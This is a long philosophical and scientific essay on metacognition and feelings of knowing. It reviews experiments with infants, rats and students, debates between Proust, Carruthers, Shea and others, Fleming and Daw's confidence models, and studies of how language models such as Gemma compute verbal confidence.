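Proust needs evidence that creatures without concepts of mind evaluate their own thinking, not just their chances of a reward. She cites an experiment by Goupil and Kouider in which infants of 12 and 18 months watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay, each infant pointed to a box and then searched it. The toy was in a pocket that the infant couldn't reach, so the experimenters could measure how long the infant kept searching. Infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that if the strength of the memory had driven the search directly, the length of the search would have depended only on the delay.

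However, an infant may remember the hiding place better on some trials than on others, even after the same delay. A strong memory would then lead her both to pick the right box and to search longer, without her evaluating the memory.

In a study by Kepecs and Mainen, rats had to identify the stronger smell in a mixture, then wait several seconds for a reward. They could also give up waiting and start again. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons in one region at the front of the brain predicted whether the rat had chosen correctly. Even when the mixture was the same, rats were willing to wait longer after right choices than after wrong ones, so they hadn't simply learned how much reward each mixture brings. But a rat's impression of the same mixture could also vary from sniff to sniff, and a clear impression could produce both a right choice and a longer wait.

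Proust also relies on studies of slightly older children. According to *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, psychologists long assumed that children couldn't monitor their thinking properly until they understood that they had mental states. Paulus, Proust and Sodian taught children of three and a half which objects went with which animals, then tested them. The children's stated confidence was no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten. Yet when they had answered correctly, they looked longer at the smiling faces that stood for high confidence.

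This suggests that something in these children tracked their accuracy before they could report it. The gap may be partly due to how the experimenters asked, since *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* reports that children of that age can judge their knowledge explicitly if the question is suitable.

### Proust's reply to Carruthers

Carruthers explains animals' curiosity and uncertainty as attitudes to questions about the world, such as where the food is. Proust accepts much of this, including that an animal can seek knowledge without having the concept of knowledge and that feelings do not metarepresent. She suggests that Carruthers's "epistemic emotions" may be what others call "metacognitive feelings".

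Proust objects that he leaves out monitoring. On his account, the emotion of curiosity makes an animal look for information, but it doesn't evaluate how well the animal's perception or memory is working. Proust asks whether a curious animal registers only that it lacks an answer or also how uncertain it is, and by what standard. If curiosity depends on a measure of uncertainty, she thinks it may be a form of procedural metacognition.

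Carruthers objects that this would make metacognition trivial. The system that controls our movements also predicts results and corrects errors, and few people would say that it thinks about itself. Proust replies with two restrictions. Metacognition has to guide the decisions of the whole person or animal, through conscious feelings that the person or animal can follow or disregard, and the activity must aim at information. Someone deciding whether to jump a ditch usually fails the second restriction, because she asks herself "Can I jump it?" and not "Do I know enough about this ditch to jump?"

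The restrictions exclude automatic control of movement, but they don't show that the remaining feelings are about thinking. Curiosity about where the food is can be conscious, aim at getting information and guide the whole animal's behavior, and Carruthers would still say that the curiosity is about food.

### Judging oneself and watching someone else

Proust and Carruthers debated in 2011 whether people judge their own learning by a different mechanism from the one they use to judge other people's. Their evidence came from experiments in Koriat and Ackerman's *Metacognition and mindreading* (2010).

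In the first experiment, 40 students studied 26 word pairs for as long as they liked and predicted after each pair how likely they were to recall it. They also watched a video of another student, who they thought was doing the same task, and predicted her recall. Half judged themselves first, and half began with the video. The video showed the student's face and her hand on the mouse, but not the words. The experimenters had edited it so that she seemed to spend either five or ten seconds on each pair, chosen at random.

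When people set their own pace, they tend to spend longer on difficult pairs, so a long study time can be a sign that they will forget the pair. The students who judged themselves first later recalled 83% of the pairs they had studied relatively briefly and 72% of those they had studied longer. The table gives the average predictions in all three experiments.

| Who made the predictions | Shorter study time | Longer study time |
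|---|---|---|
| First experiment: students judging themselves first | 75.2% | 53.9% |
| First experiment: students judging the other learner first | 58.4% | 53.5% |
| First experiment: students judging the other learner after themselves | 69.8% | 52.6% |
| Second experiment: students judging themselves first | 64.5% | 54.9% |
| Second experiment: students judging the other learner first | 55.0% | 58.2% |
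| Second experiment: students judging the other learner after themselves | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| Third experiment: students judging the other learner after studying without making predictions | 60.6% | 55.8% |

Students who began with themselves gave lower predictions for pairs they had studied longer, with a gamma correlation of −0.40. For those who began with the video, the correlation was −0.06, which could easily be chance. Fifteen of these 20 observers said they had gone by study time, but nine of them thought longer study meant worse recall and six thought it meant better recall. Among students who had already judged themselves, 14 of the 15 who went by study time thought longer study meant worse recall.

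The second experiment, with 50 students, used randomly paired words and let observers see the pairs. Students who began with the video again showed no reliable pattern. Those who had judged themselves first leaned towards the rule that longer study means worse recall, but the tendency was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, 25 students studied the pairs without predicting their recall, and afterwards showed little sign of applying the rule to the other learner.

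Koriat and Ackerman conclude that people apply the rule to themselves without noticing it. Making predictions gives people a chance to notice that they feel less sure after a long effort, and they can then apply this observation to someone else as an explicit theory. When the researchers asked students how they had judged their own learning, nearly all mentioned how closely the words were related rather than how long they had studied.

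The comparison is flawed because the experimenters set the study times in the video but only measured the learners' own. A learner who saw that two words were closely related might have moved on quickly and predicted success without using study time as a cue. Random pairing should make this less likely, and in the second experiment the correlation for students who judged themselves first was only half as strong, at −0.20.

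### One mechanism or two

Proust cited these experiments in a comment on Carruthers's 2011 essay. She argued that learners pick up cues from their own activity, while observers rely on a naive theory that longer study produces better memory. If so, people know their own thinking through a different mechanism than they use for other people's. She overstated what the observers did, since as a group they did not follow that theory. But her argument requires only a difference between the two kinds of judgment, and Koriat and Ackerman found one.

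Carruthers replied that the mindreading faculty could learn the rule from the students' own studying, but not when they only watched. Proust had anticipated this answer and objected that learners were unaware of using the rule. Carruthers said we should expect this, because people aren't normally conscious of what goes on inside the mindreading faculty.

It isn't clear when the faculty would have learned the rule. The students took the recall test only after making all their predictions, so they couldn't have discovered during the task that long study went with forgetting. Those who began with the video used the rule for themselves soon afterwards. The faculty must therefore have learned it earlier, perhaps over years of studying, but that doesn't explain why it didn't apply the same rule to the student in the video.

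Carruthers could answer that the mindreading faculty had learned to interpret the *feeling* of effort, which an observer doesn't have. Koriat and Ackerman allow for this possibility. But if the difference comes from what the faculty receives, one mechanism would produce the same results as two, so the experiments can't show whether there is one or two.

In a later study, *Judgments of Learning Depend on How Learners Interpret Study Effort*, Koriat, Nussinson and Ackerman (2014) led learners to attribute extra study time on a pair either to its difficulty or to their own decision to work harder on it. The learners' predictions depended on the interpretation. This supports Carruthers's claim that people interpret such cues. But when a learner interprets her effort as a sign that a pair is difficult, her conclusion may still be about the pair.

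Carruthers also told Proust that she had slightly misstated his thesis. He claims that people need mindreading to know their own *attitudes*, but he accepts that feelings of fluency or effort help them manage their thinking without mindreading. A feeling of difficulty can simply motivate someone to try another approach. He was happy for Proust to call this "procedural self-knowledge", as long as nobody took it to involve thoughts about thoughts.

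### Feeling that a conclusion follows

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, goes further than Proust and argues that feelings of this kind represent one's own thinking. He begins with Paul Boghossian's example of an anxious man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", finds himself concluding that there is much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought causes the second, but the man has no sense that it follows.

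A purely first-order account treats reasoning as just a flexible way of passing from one thought to another, which leaves out the sense that a conclusion follows. Boghossian proposes that a reasoner takes the conclusion to follow from the premises. If this requires an explicit belief, reasoning may be too demanding for children and animals. It may also lead to a regress, because the belief would be a further premise and the reasoner would need another belief to connect it to the conclusion.

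Shea suggests that the man lacks a feeling of reliability. Suppose that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. Someone who sees green at the top will easily conclude that the bottom is red. Now suppose that if a card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom, and that the bottom isn't yellow. It follows that the top isn't blue, but most people find this step harder. Shea proposes that each step produces a stronger or weaker feeling of reliability, which affects whether the person accepts the conclusion or stops to check it. The feeling weakens if steps of that type lead to contradictions or failed plans. A person can have this feeling without having the concept of reliability.

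Psychologists have mostly studied how confident people are in a conclusion, not whether they have a separate feeling about the step that led to it. The feeling Shea proposes is therefore a hypothesis, although he can point to similar feelings about memory and perception.

Shea also argues that the feeling has a correctness condition, roughly *this transition is reliable*. The feeling tends to accompany reliable transitions, and people's thinking depends on it for that reason. A barometer, by contrast, does not use its own readings. On Shea's account, a person who lacks the concept of a thought could still represent something about her own thinking. He calls this nonconceptual metarepresentation, using "metarepresentation" more broadly than Carruthers did in 2011. Proust rejects the label even for feelings.

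A critic could reply that the feeling is about the subject matter. Shea says it also accompanies steps such as the one from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal". In that step, the critic could say, it might represent only how closely being a whale is connected with being a mammal. Shea can answer that the same feeling accompanies steps about cards, whales and much else, and that its function is to regulate the reasoning. This makes his interpretation plausible but doesn't rule out the critic's.

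### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the argument over whether these feelings are "metacognitive" comes from the word's two senses, and Nagel remarks that how broadly researchers use it is somewhat arbitrary. Proust and Carruthers both accept that a feeling can guide thinking without a thought about thinking. But when a reader suggested that their theories are close, Proust disagreed, because she holds that animals monitor the accuracy of their own perception and Carruthers denies it.

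Nagel disagrees with Proust about fluency as well as about the word. She believes that fluency guides people's thinking only when they take it to be about one of their own mental states. She describes an experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who had to recall twelve rated themselves less assertive, apparently because they found the recall difficult. The effect disappeared when the experimenters played music and said that it made such memories harder to recall.

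Nagel adds that people can learn to reverse how they interpret fluency. They normally find statements in high-contrast colors more believable, but after feedback that such statements were false, they began to distrust them. They also came to distrust statements that seemed familiar because they had seen them before. She compares this to a cat learning that the sound of a can opener means food.

The comparison weakens her case, because the cat doesn't need to think about its own hearing to learn what the sound means. People might likewise learn to distrust easy statements without thinking about their minds, and participants in the color experiment reported no awareness that contrast had influenced them. The music experiment is better evidence for her view, because people who blame the music for their difficulty are presumably thinking about their own attempts to remember. It shows that people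 can interpret the feeling this way, but not that they must do so before it influences them.

In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan raises a doubt he takes from the psychologist Josef Perner. A monkey that skips a trial may judge that the trial is difficult without being aware of its own uncertainty. That judgment need not be about the monkey's mind just because difficulty depends on who attempts the trial. Whether a room feels hot also depends on who is in it, yet "this room is hot" is a thought about the room. Langland-Hassan thinks Proust has no answer to this doubt.

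Langland-Hassan proposes that judgments of difficulty are first-order but are one step in ordinary self-knowledge. On some accounts, a person can tell whether she believes there are clowns on Jupiter by asking whether there are any, but this doesn't explain how she knows when she has *no* opinion. He suggests that she follows the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer", and judges the difficulty by trying to answer. The woman with the O could use a similar rule in reverse, concluding that she probably knows the capital because her search seems to be going well. The feeling could then be first-order and her conclusion higher-order.

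However we use the word "metacognition", there is still disagreement about whether an evaluation can be about one's own thinking without representing it as thinking. Something similar is ordinary in perception, where a dog can see the mail carrier without seeing her *as* a mail carrier. But the dog is looking at her, whereas the woman's feeling that the name is close could be about her search or about the question she is trying to answer. The feeling depends on how the search is going, but the example of the hot room shows that this isn't enough to make it about the search.

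Shea's approach offers a way to argue that the woman's feeling is about the search, based on what the feeling tracks and how her mind uses it. But Langland-Hassan warns that if representing one's own states without concepts were enough for metacognition, swatting a fly might count, because the brain controls the movement by comparing predictions with results. Shea accepts that fairly simple computations, widespread among animals, may involve representations of this kind. If Shea is right, the woman's feeling could be higher-order before she interprets it, but so could a great many states in creatures that have no concept of knowledge.

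## What would make a cue-based judgment about one's own knowledge

The woman's feeling that the name is close usually goes with knowing the name, but this alone doesn't make it a feeling about what she knows. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms until it breaks a circuit and turns off the furnace. Its shape tracks the temperature closely, yet we can explain how the thermostat works without supposing that the strip represents anything. Her feeling might likewise keep her searching without representing what she knows.

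### Tracking knowledge and representing it

Some theorists have nevertheless tried to define representation by how well one state tracks another. In Fred Dretske's 1981 version, a state carries information about something only if it makes that thing certain. As Sebastián and Artiga point out in *Information and Metacognition*, this makes error impossible. When the woman thinks of a B because she half-remembers Bamako, her feeling of knowing couldn't be mistaken, because on Dretske's definition a feeling that sometimes arises without knowledge isn't about knowledge at all.

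More recent theories compare probabilities instead. Under Usher's 2001 definition, a state *R* represents *S* if it meets two conditions. *S* must make *R* more likely than anything else does, so that P(*R* | *S*) > P(*R* | *S′*) for every alternative *S′*. And *R* must make *S* more likely than any other representation *R′* does, so that P(*S* | *R*) > P(*S* | *R′*). A state can meet both conditions and still sometimes occur by mistake.

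Sebastián and Artiga object that such theories can't distinguish a representation *of* another representation from one that another representation merely causes. In their example, the brain processes color and motion separately, then combines them into a representation of a red moving object. This combined state depends on the earlier representation of motion, and it probably tracks that representation at least as well as it tracks red moving objects, because the visual system sometimes detects motion where there is none. If most moving things were red, the definition could imply that someone watching a red ball roll past is representing her own visual processing.

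The same difficulty arises for the woman's feeling. Suppose she has a strong feeling on 90% of the occasions when a fragment comes to mind, but on only 70% of those when the name is in her memory, because sometimes the name is there but no fragment comes. Usher's first condition then implies that the feeling is not about her knowledge, since a fragment makes the feeling more likely than knowledge does. But by this reasoning, a doctor's diagnosis might be about the fever instead of the infection.

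One could try to repair the definition by excluding everything inside the system's own computations, as the philosopher Chris Eliasmith has proposed. The fragments would then no longer count as what the feeling is about. But Sebastián and Artiga reply that this would also, by definition, prevent anyone from representing their own mental states in this way.

They also point out that tracking depends on a person's surroundings. Under some conditions, a chance correlation between two kinds of object would imply that someone could no longer form the belief that she is seeing red. Likewise, if the woman moved to a town where people asked her only about capitals that were both famous and known to her, her thought "I know this" might become a thought about fame, which is hard to believe. We can judge how far to trust her judgment by how closely it tracks her knowledge, but we need something else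 to determine whether it is about her knowledge.

### What calling it a representation would explain

The philosopher William Ramsey (2007) thinks that researchers use the word "representation" too freely, and in *Representation Reconsidered* he compares their habit with the history of the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere kept the stars in formation as they circled the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns and the stars stand still, so the stars no longer needed a sphere to hold them in formation, but he and others kept the spheres anyway. Ramsey argues that many newer theories of the mind have kept representations in much the same way, until the word means little more than an inner state that has effects.

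Ramsey therefore sets the job description challenge, which says that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to say what this explains. He thinks we could often just as well call the state a causal relay. Sprevak, who reviewed the book, notes that on this view cognitive scientists could stop talking about representation and carry on with roughly the same research. The thermostat's strip is such a relay. If the woman's feeling only prolonged her search, we could treat it as a relay too.

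Ward (2026) suggests that a state that directs behavior has a better claim to be a representation, and that the label explains something, if the state can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behavior. The strip can only break its circuit, but the woman's judgment might lead her to go on searching, ask her friend for a moment's quiet, or turn down the offer of an atlas.

Representations can also explain failure. Shea gives the example of people with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they misrepresent the world. Suppose the B from Bamako makes the woman turn down the atlas and bet her friend ten dollars, and she loses the bet. Saying that she took something false to be true is more informative than tracing a separate causal chain behind each action, because it explains why both actions made sense to her and why both turned out badly.

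This meets Ramsey's challenge without making her judgment higher-order. She may have wrongly believed she knew the capital, but she would have acted the same way if she had wrongly believed she was about to get the answer right.

### What function adds

Another approach defines a state's content by what the state is for. In the best-known version, by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, the content is what must be true if the processes that use the state are to do their job. When a small dark thing flies past a frog, a signal in the frog's visual system makes it snap. The signal may track small dark things better than food, since frogs also snap at pellets. But snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the dark thing was edible, so on Millikan's approach the signal is about food.

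Sebastián and Artiga consider whether such an account could rescue informational theories. Evolution might have selected some brain structures because they indicate things in the world, and others because they indicate the organism's internal states. Two signals could then differ in content even if they tracked exactly the same things.

This gives Koriat's theory some of the support it lacked. A strong feeling of knowing makes a person keep searching her memory, and searching longer normally helps only if the answer is there. The feeling could therefore be about what is in memory, even though it tracks fragments more closely. It could also be wrong, as it is when she thinks of Bamako.

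However, the feeling also influences whether people volunteer an answer or bet on one, and these decisions succeed whenever the answer is right, even if it was a lucky guess. People also learn from such results which feelings to trust. So the feeling's function could be to indicate that an answer is stored, or only that an attempt will succeed. In ordinary life, stored answers and successful attempts go together so often that evolution and learning may never have had to separate them.

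Shea combines the two approaches when he argues that a feeling of reliability is about one's own reasoning, since he relies on both what the feeling tracks and how the mind uses it. Another of his examples is a signal that helps animals learn from rewards. Suppose a monkey's brain estimates that pressing a lever will bring five drops of juice, and eight arrive. A signal of +3 then raises the estimate for next time. According to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Shea holds that the signal indicates the estimate's inaccuracy. That would make it higher-order, since it would be about another representation.

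But the signal could also be about the juice, and mean that there was more of it than usual. The signal's size and its effect on the estimate are the same on either reading, so we need evidence that would favor one over the other.

### Three marks of higher-order content

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) imagine a language model that produces "my activations were altered" whenever an internal signal passes a threshold. ("Activations" are the numbers the model computes as it processes text.) Its reports could be highly reliable even if nothing in the model represented the signal as a signal. They draw a similar distinction between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" one, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

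An appendix lists three properties that would be stronger evidence, though still not proof, that a state is about the system's own processing. The state should generalize as its supposed content requires. Later processes should use the state as information about the system's own processing. The cue that triggers the state should make it possible to tell what the state is about.

If the woman judges that the name is in her memory, her judgment should generalize. Her confidence should respond to any good evidence that the name is there, such as the O, a memory of naming the capital in a quiz last week, or her friend's remark that she told him the name on Tuesday. She should also make similar judgments about songs, faces and telephone numbers, because people can have these in memory too. If only fragments of names affected her judgment, it would more likely be about how well this kind of search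 is going. Her *feeling* may be narrow in this way, since the friend's remark may not make the name seem any closer, but she would probably still conclude from the remark that she must know it.

Singh and colleagues mention calibration, hedging and control as uses that would count. For the woman, searching a little longer is a weak test, since anyone who expected to succeed would do it. A better test would be a decision that depends on what she knows. Suppose she must write the capitals on a blank map in an exam tomorrow and has time to revise only half of them. It would make sense to skip Burkina Faso if she thought she had the name in memory, but not merely because the capital is famous or because she could pick it from a list. She should also expect her friend to know the capital if she thinks it is well known, but she has no reason to if she is relying on her own memory of last week's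 quiz.

To tell whether a judgment is about knowledge or only about its cue, we need cases where one is present without the other. Singh and colleagues would test their imagined model with a large signal not caused by tampering, and with tampering that left the signal small. For the woman, the corresponding cases are a fragment without the knowledge, and the knowledge without a fragment. She may remember the O but then realize it came from Ouarzazate, a Moroccan town she read about that morning. Or her mind may go blank although she remembers naming the capital in a quiz last week. If she discounts the O in the first case and trusts her memory of the quiz in the second, her judgment isn't simply about fragments.

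A judgment can be about a person's own knowledge even if it is mistaken, as when people in Koriat's experiments gave high ratings to letter strings they had remembered wrongly. What the person does after learning that the cue is misleading matters more than whether she gets every such case right.

Even if her judgment is separate from its cue, she could still be judging something that accompanies knowledge rather than knowledge itself. The table shows how three possible judgments should change when she learns something new, if everything else stays the same.

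| What she learns | "The capital is well known" | "I will pick the right city" | "The name is in my memory" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list has two cities instead of four | No change | More likely | No change |
| Her friend will whisper the answer before she picks | No change | More likely | No change |
| She named the capital in a quiz last week | No change | More likely | More likely |
| The O came from Ouarzazate | No change | Less likely | Less likely |

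The clearest prediction comes from changing the number of cities. If she is 60% sure that she knows the name, and would otherwise guess blindly, her chance of picking the right city is 70% with four options and 80% with two. If she answers "70%" and then "80%", she is estimating her success, whereas if she answers "60%" both times, she is judging something that doesn't depend on the list. In Koriat's experiment with four-letter strings, the students always rated their chances for a test with eight options, so their ratings could not show which of these they were judging.

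A critic could keep adjusting the first-order explanation, perhaps by saying that the woman is estimating how she would do with no list, no help from her friend and plenty of time. That estimate would behave very much like a judgment about her memory. But the critic then has to credit her with a whole set of estimates about attempts she may never make, and explain why they all rise when she remembers the quiz and fall when she remembers Ouarzazate. A single belief, that the name is in her memory, would explain the whole pattern. Parsimony was a reason to prefer first-order explanations of a monkey that skips a trial, but here it favors a higher-order one.

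### One signal or two

Singh and colleagues call a computation "second-order" only if its content concerns another state or process. Other researchers use the term for a way of working out one's confidence, which need not have content about another state or process. The most influential account of this sort is Fleming and Daw's (2017) *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. They model choices between two options, such as whether a pattern of dots is moving left or right, but expect the approach to extend to memory.

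Suppose the woman's list has only two cities. Let *d* be +1 if the capital is Bobo-Dioulasso and −1 if it is Ouagadougou, and assume she begins with no reason to favor either. Her memory gives her a signal *x*, equal to *d* plus random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She chooses Bobo-Dioulasso (*a* = +1) if *x* is above zero, and Ouagadougou (*a* = −1) if it isn't. Her confidence, *z*, is again the probability that her choice is correct.

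In the first-order model, the signal that determines her choice also determines her confidence. A signal of *x* is e^(2*x*) times as likely if *d* is +1 as it is if *d* is −1. When she chooses +1, her confidence is therefore:

*z* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

If *x* is 0.4, she chooses Bobo-Dioulasso with a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Her confidence can never fall below 0.5, so she can be unsure of her choice but can't think it was probably wrong. This is because any signal that made Ouagadougou seem more likely would have led her to choose it instead.

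People do sometimes think this, often within moments of pressing the wrong button. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, this is possible because confidence depends on a separate signal *y*, which is also equal to *d* plus noise. The process that produces her confidence has *y* and can register which city she chose, but it doesn't have *x*. It combines the two pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule:

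P(*d* | *y*, *a*) ∝ P(*d* | *y*) × P(*a* | *y*, *d*)

Suppose that *x* is again 0.4, so she picks Bobo-Dioulasso, but that *y* is −1.5. Perhaps she now recalls a news report that placed the president's palace in Ouagadougou. On its own, *y* gives odds of e^(−3), or about 0.05 to 1, that the capital is Bobo-Dioulasso. But her choice is also evidence. If the noise in the two signals is independent, she would choose Bobo-Dioulasso 84.1% of the time if it were the capital and 15.9% of the time if it weren't. The combined odds are:

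e^(−3) × 0.841 / 0.159 ≈ 0.264

Her confidence is 0.264 / 1.264, or about 0.21. She thinks that she has probably made a mistake, and she is right.

With these figures, her confidence falls below 0.5 whenever *y* points against her choice by more than about 0.83. This happens after about 57% of her wrong choices but only 3% of her right ones. She would catch fewer mistakes if the two signals shared more of their noise. If the signals were identical, the model would reduce to the first-order one and she could not catch any.

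A person can also detect errors without a second-order computation. Fleming and Daw describe a "postdecisional" model, in which a person keeps the original signal and adds later evidence to it. If the −1.5 arrived after the choice, the total would be −1.1, and her confidence would be 1 / (1 + e^(2.2)), or about 0.10. She would detect the error without treating her choice as evidence, because she would still have the signal behind it. In the second-order model, she has lost that signal or never had access to it, so she weights her choice by how reliable her choices usually are. Her confidence is therefore 0.21 rather than 0.10, even though the signal behind this particular choice was weak.

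The second-order model therefore predicts that making a choice affects confidence. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied earlier. Confidence ratings given after the decision separated right decisions from wrong ones better than ratings given just before it. The model also predicts lower confidence overall after a choice, but that difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which confidence was more informative when people could draw on their own actions, though average confidence fell in only one. These results favor the second-order model over the simplest first-order one, at least in some tasks.

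### Second-order without being higher-order

Inference is part of what makes Fleming and Daw's second model second-order. If the woman had direct access to the signal behind her choice, and her other signal added nothing to it, she would not need to work out what her choice revealed. Fleming and Daw describe the calculation as equivalent to judging how another person has performed. If her friend had the signal *y* and saw her point to Bobo-Dioulasso, he could use the same formula and would also get 0.21. So this account of self-evaluation does not support the idea that a judgment must be direct to be about oneself.

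But the model doesn't show that her confidence is higher-order either. In both models, confidence is the probability that a choice was right, and the models differ only in how a person estimates it. If estimating this probability were enough for a higher-order judgment, the first-order model would produce one too. Confidence of 0.21 could still be doubt about either her own decision or a city.

The same formula applies to systems without minds. A factory gauge might be right 84.1% of the time about whether a tank is full. If the gauge indicates "full" and a second sensor gives a signal of −1.5, a controller that receives both can calculate a probability of 0.21 that the gauge is right. The controller has then evaluated one device's output partly from separate evidence, as the second-order model requires, but few people would say that it had thought about a thought.

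A defender of the higher-order interpretation could point to a step the example omits. In Fleming and Daw's full model, the person infers the likely values of *x*, the signal behind her choice, and then averages over them. They describe this as inferring the state of the decider. If her brain did represent those likely values, it would be representing another of its own internal states, and that representation would be higher-order whether or not she had any concept of a mental state.

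The formula doesn't require that step, though. In the example, the averaging produces a single figure, 84.1%, and a person could learn from feedback how often her choices are right without representing the signal behind them. Fleming and Daw leave this open, because they describe what a person computes and not how the brain computes it. The evidence that choices affect confidence doesn't settle the question, since a process that had only learned the 84.1% would show the same effect.

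Beliefs about one's own reliability are more likely to have higher-order content. Fleming and Daw show that people who misjudge how noisy their signals are would be overconfident or underconfident. If the woman believed that her choices were right 95% of the time, the same evidence would give odds of e^(−3) × 0.95 / 0.05, or about 0.95, that her choice was right. Her confidence would rise from 0.21 to 0.49, and she would be much less sure that she had made a mistake.

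A judgment can be affected by sensory noise without the person estimating that noise. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* applies this distinction to people's ratings of how much control they had over an event. The ratings depended on sensory noise, but two models could explain this, and only one required people to estimate the noise in their own senses. The paper concludes that the ratings did not involve metacognition.

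Suppose a doctor tells the woman that her new medicine will make her memory for names unreliable until tomorrow. If her confidence depends on a rate she learned from feedback about capitals, it should stay the same until she makes some mistakes. If it depends on a belief about her own memory, she can lower it at once, for the names of singers as well as cities, without changing her estimate of her friend's memory. She can then return to her usual confidence when the medicine wears off.

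## What language models' confidence judgments are based on

Asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, a language model can answer "Ouagadougou" and add that it is 70% sure. That figure might depend on the probability the model assigned to the word, on how well known the capital is, or on a separate evaluation of the answer. Researchers can investigate this more directly in some models than in people, because they can read and change the numbers inside those models as they run.

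A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities are one measure of its confidence. Another is its verbal confidence, the number or phrase it produces when asked how sure it is. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, traces research on models' self-knowledge back at least to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

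*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways confidence can be accurate. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Its confidence is sensitive if it rates right answers higher than wrong ones. Researchers often measure sensitivity with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ratings unrelated to accuracy score 0.5, and perfect ones score 1. But a model could do well on both measures using many different cues.

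### A signal stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or has already done so by the time it finishes answering. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They showed Gemma a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

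Gemma processes text in order, so the activations (numbers) it computes at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the request for a rating that follows. If those activations influence the rating, Gemma must have begun to form its confidence before it reached the request.

The researchers first tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs. They took the 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated highest and the 25 it had rated lowest, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest when they steered layers 21 to 25. At the last token before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if Gemma stored a signal at the line break and retrieved it later.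 Steering at the token immediately after the line break had no effect.

In a patching experiment, the researchers replaced the activations encoding the answer with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Then restoring the original activations at the line break, in one layer only, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

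The line break carries something about confidence that transfers from one question to another. To test whether it just held a copy of the answer for Gemma to evaluate later, the researchers swapped line-break activations between questions. When an answer that Gemma had rated highly received the activations from one it had rated poorly, its rating fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised ratings. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings didn't produce these shifts.

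The researchers also stopped the last token before the rating from drawing directly on the question and answer, which had no more effect than a control. Stopping that token from drawing directly on the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, but only with a short version of the request. With the full version, the signal could probably still reach that token through the hundred or more tokens in between.

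The basis of the stored signal is less clear. The researchers calculated six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the lowest, which together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. A probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the ratings from Gemma's activations at the line break, explained a further 38%. Steering the activations just before the answer, which determine its first token, left the ratings unchanged. The researchers conclude that Gemma evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than merely reading off how fluently it produced the answer.

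The figures rule out a simple readout of the six summaries, but those summaries covered only the answer Gemma gave, not how much probability it had given to other answers. The extra information also did not make the ratings more accurate than token probabilities, since the average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75.

Patching gave similar results with mathematics problems, with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. But in Magistral, removing the signal at the line break had no effect, apparently because the reasoning text already contained the same information. The researchers did not test small changes in wording or an instruction to sound confident, either of which might change the rating without changing the stored signal.

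### Predicting accuracy before answering

Gemma's ratings resemble a person's confidence in an answer they have already given. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied something closer to a feeling of knowing. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with some topics left out of the training.

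Before training, the models' verbal predictions had almost no correlation with their accuracy on those topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from the change in format, because the researchers read the later predictions from a probe instead of the models' verbal answers. Training also left each network unable to answer the questions itself, so it was predicting the original model's accuracy.

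Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained predictions followed. Besides accuracy, they calculated output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are. For a question with *M* options, to which the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, it is:

consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

*H* is the entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every option the same probability. Consistency is then 0, and it rises to 1 if the model assigns all the probability to one option. The table applies the formula to invented probabilities for the capital of Burkina Faso.

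| Ouagadougou (correct) | Bobo-Dioulasso | Each of two other cities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that keeps choosing the same wrong answer scores as highly for consistency as one that keeps choosing the right answer, and the trained predictions often followed consistency. On medical topics outside its training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It predicted success on many questions for which it repeatedly chose the same wrong option.

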